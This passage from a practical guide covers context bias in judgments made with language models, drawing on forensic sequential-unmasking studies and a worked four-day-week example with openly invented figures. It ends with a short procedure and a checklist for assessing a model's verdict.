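Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) propose linear sequential unmasking in *Context Management Toolbox*. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene on its own and records its features and a level of confidence before seeing the suspect's print. An earlier version of the method allowed any later change as long as the examiner documented it. Dror and colleagues would restrict changes, for example by capping their number or requiring another examiner to do a blind review before anyone changes a high-confidence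 judgement.

A record of changes is useful, but a change alone is weak evidence of bias. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (2014), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues had 170 examiners mark a print before seeing the one they had to compare it with. The examiners had added or deleted features in 90.3% of the matches they declared, and all but one of those matches were correct. In the one false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching features after seeing the second print. A verdict that rests almost entirely on later additions is therefore worth rechecking.

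The same check works with a model. The user can ask for the main flaws along with each verdict, then see which ones the model lists only after the reveal. If it lists "the sample is too small" only after the user reveals that the author is a student, the user can check the text to see whether the sample is too small.

With a model, the user should reveal the fact in a new conversation, so that the first verdict can't act as an anchor.

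When there are several facts to reveal, an expanded version of the method, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. These criteria can conflict, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is still unclear how investigators could apply them. Revealing one fact at a time still shows which one changed the verdict. Forensic laboratories can keep track with the worksheet described in CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025). For a model, a spreadsheet with one row per call is enough.

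### The second verdict is still exposed

Staged disclosure protects only the first verdict. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, showed this with 252 people who work in death investigation. They judged four deaths from single gunshot wounds, using autopsy photographs and a background story with pictures of the scene. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but the background suggested suicide for some and homicide for others.

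In one case, 2 participants said suicide and 22 said homicide after seeing only the autopsy photographs. After the same group saw background information that suggested suicide, 28 said suicide and 3 said homicide.

The paper reports a change of 45.4% when the background came second and 16.3% when it came first. These figures compare the totals for each verdict before and after, so they aren't the share of people who changed their minds. They also don't show whether the order affected where people ended up. Adding the final verdicts from all four cases does:

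| Background suggests | Background shown first | Background shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 59 suicide, 20 homicide | 94 suicide, 5 homicide |
| Homicide | 4 suicide, 82 homicide | 6 suicide, 99 homicide |

Holding the background back did not protect the final verdicts. In the last column, they followed the background more closely when it suggested suicide, and about equally closely when it suggested homicide.

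This shows that looking at the autopsy first didn't make people hold on to their first conclusion. It did put that conclusion on record, so anyone reading the file could see how much of the final verdict came from the story. The result doesn't prove that the participants were biased, because investigators often need the background to tell a suicide from a homicide. A large share of answers were also missing or "undetermined".

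The same benefit appeared when Christian and Mazor gave disputes to GPT-4.1. Whenever the model overrode its blinded copy, both verdicts were visible, leaving what they call a "clear paper trail".

Before the reveal, the user should decide how the hidden fact ought to affect the verdict, and whether the verdict from before or after the reveal will count if they differ. Recording that the verdict changed doesn't show whether the change was justified.

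The reveal can also come too late. If an employer shortlists applicants on blinded scores and reveals their backgrounds only at the interview, the employer will already have rejected the talented engineer in the example by Dwork and colleagues. Every applicant has to go through both stages before the employer rejects anyone.

### A worked assessment of the four-day week

All the numbers in this example are invented. A manager has drafted a report arguing that a four-day week raises output and wants to know whether to send it to the board. The report describes a pilot in which 12 teams moved from five eight-hour days to four, at the same pay, for six months. The teams completed 6% more customer requests each week than before.

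The manager first defines the question as whether the shorter week increased the teams' weekly output. Asking "Is this a good report?" would mix judgments of the evidence with judgments of the writing. The answer will be a probability from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that the evidence favours neither side. The manager also writes down a rule to send the report if the probability is at least 0.75 and revise it otherwise.

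Next, a second model restates the claim neutrally in a separate conversation. "Our pilot proves that people get more done in four days" becomes "The shorter week increased the teams' weekly output." The negation is "The shorter week did not increase the teams' weekly output", which also covers the possibility that nothing changed.

The assessor also needs the evidence against the claim. A colleague who doubts the claim summarises the problems, using the same pilot records. The colleague points out that the teams had volunteered and that the company introduced new scheduling software in the same month. The manager summarises the supporting evidence at the same length and in the same format.

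The manager then deletes names, job titles, the company's name and the phrase "as I have argued for years". The number of teams and the fact that they volunteered stay in, because they are evidence. The prompt now reads:

> Below are two summaries of evidence from one workplace pilot. Using only this evidence, how likely is it that the following statement is true? Give a probability from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the evidence favours neither answer, and list the main reasons. Statement: "The shorter week increased the teams' weekly output."

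Before using the prompt, the manager runs the guess test. A fresh copy of the model reads the prompt and guesses whether the person who prepared it supports the shorter week. It answers "supports" in 9 of 10 runs, but in only 3 of 10 for a version that the sceptical colleague prepared. The manager finds the heading "Why the pilot worked" above the first summary and changes it to "Summary 1". The model now answers "supports" in 6 of 10 runs for the manager's version and 5 of 10 for the colleague's, so the obvious clue is gone, although ten runs per version are too few to reveal a subtle one.

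There are two polarities and two orders of evidence. Running each of the four combinations five times takes 20 calls, each in a new conversation with memory off:

| Statement | Evidence shown first | Five answers | Average | Implied probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | For | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Claim | Against | 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
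| Negation | For | 0.45, 0.50, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Negation | Against | 0.55, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The average is 0.62 for the claim and 0.50 for its negation, so the balanced estimate is:

(0.62 + 1 − 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.56

The results for the four versions range from 0.47 to 0.66, so whether the model rates the claim as more likely true than false depends on the version. But all 20 answers imply a probability below 0.75, so the decision to revise the report would be the same with any of them. A manager who had asked only about the claim, with the supporting evidence first, would have reported 0.66.

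### Revealing the author's record

The manager collected the pilot data, and nobody else has checked them. The manager also ran three earlier pilots, and for each one a later analysis by other people found a smaller effect than the manager had reported. This record passes the relevance test, because nobody can tell from the summaries whether the 6% figure is also too high. Before the reveal, the manager writes down that it should lower the probability.

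The open prompt is the same as the blinded one with two added sentences: "The person who collected these data ran three earlier workplace pilots. Later analyses by other people found smaller effects in all three." Another 20 calls give these averages:

| Statement | Evidence shown first | Implied probability, blinded | Implied probability, record shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | For | 0.66 | 0.58 |
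| Claim | Against | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Negation | For | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Negation | Against | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Balanced estimate | | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The drop of 0.07 is larger than chance would easily explain. If nothing had changed, two such estimates would rarely differ by more than about 0.03, given how much the first 20 answers varied. The manager also tries a placebo, replacing the record with two sentences about the office building. The estimate is then 0.55, so extra text explains little of the drop.

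The odds formula shows how much weight the model gave to the record. The odds fell from 0.56 ÷ 0.44 = 1.27 to 0.49 ÷ 0.51 = 0.96, about three-quarters of their earlier value. The model answered as if this record were three-quarters as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. The manager can ask someone who knows the earlier pilots whether that ratio is reasonable, which is much easier to judge than whether the model was biased.

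The manager's note to the board, or to anyone else who relies on the assessment, could be this short:

> We asked [model and version] on [date] whether the shorter week increased the teams' weekly output. Without information about the author, it gave a probability of 0.56 (0.47 to 0.66 across four versions of the prompt). When told about the author's earlier pilots, it gave 0.49 (0.41 to 0.58). Each figure comes from 20 calls. We had decided beforehand to send the report only if the probability was 0.75 or above.

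The ranges show how far the verdict moved with the wording and the order. They aren't confidence intervals for whether the four-day week works.

Both verdicts lead to the same decision here. If they had fallen on opposite sides of 0.75, the next step would be to have someone else check the pilot data. The record matters mainly because nobody else has checked it. A comparison with teams that kept a five-day week would help even more, because it could separate the effect of the shorter week from the effect of the new software.

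The full procedure takes about 100 calls, including 40 for the guess test. That is reasonable for a report to the board, but too much for most everyday questions.

### One chat window and five minutes

A shorter version keeps the steps that do the most for the least effort:

1. Start a new conversation with memory and custom instructions off.
2. Paste in the text without names, job titles or anything that shows what you hope to hear.
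3. Ask how likely the main claim is to be true, from 0 to 1, given the evidence in the text. Write the number down.
4. Start another new conversation and ask the same question about the negation of the claim.
5. Subtract the second answer from 1 and average the result with the first answer. If one is above 0.5 and the other is below, report no stable verdict.
6. If you left out a fact that passes the relevance test, add it, repeat steps 3 to 5 in new conversations, and keep both results.

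For example, if the model gives 0.70 to the claim and 0.40 to its negation, the second answer implies 0.60 for the claim, and the average is 0.65. An assessor comparing two drafts would swap their order in step 4 instead of negating a claim, and one scoring a single draft would repeat the same prompt.

With only one run of each version, a drop from 0.65 to 0.60 after the reveal could easily be chance, but a drop to 0.30 would be worth investigating with more runs.

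### What to ask about a reported verdict

A reader learns almost nothing from "An AI checked the argument and gave it 8 out of 10." A second model's opinion can be worth less than it seems if that model has seen the first one's score. Dror recounts a case with the same problem, in which an Oregon court in 2024 barred prosecutors from saying that a second examiner had verified a firearms result, because the second examiner already knew the first one's conclusion.

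Someone who receives a model's verdict should ask:

- What exactly was the question, and did the user fix it and the scale before seeing any answers?
- Which model and version gave the verdict, on what date, and did it have memory, custom instructions or web access?
- What did the user remove from the prompt, and what did they leave in?
- Could the model guess what was missing?
- Who summarised or restated the text, and did that person or model know which answer the user wanted?
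- Which orders and wordings did the user try, and how many times did they run each?
- How far apart were the answers, and did the user discard any?
- Did the model learn anything after its first verdict, and how much did the verdict change?
- If a second assessor agreed, had it seen the first verdict?
- How often is this model right about similar questions with known answers?
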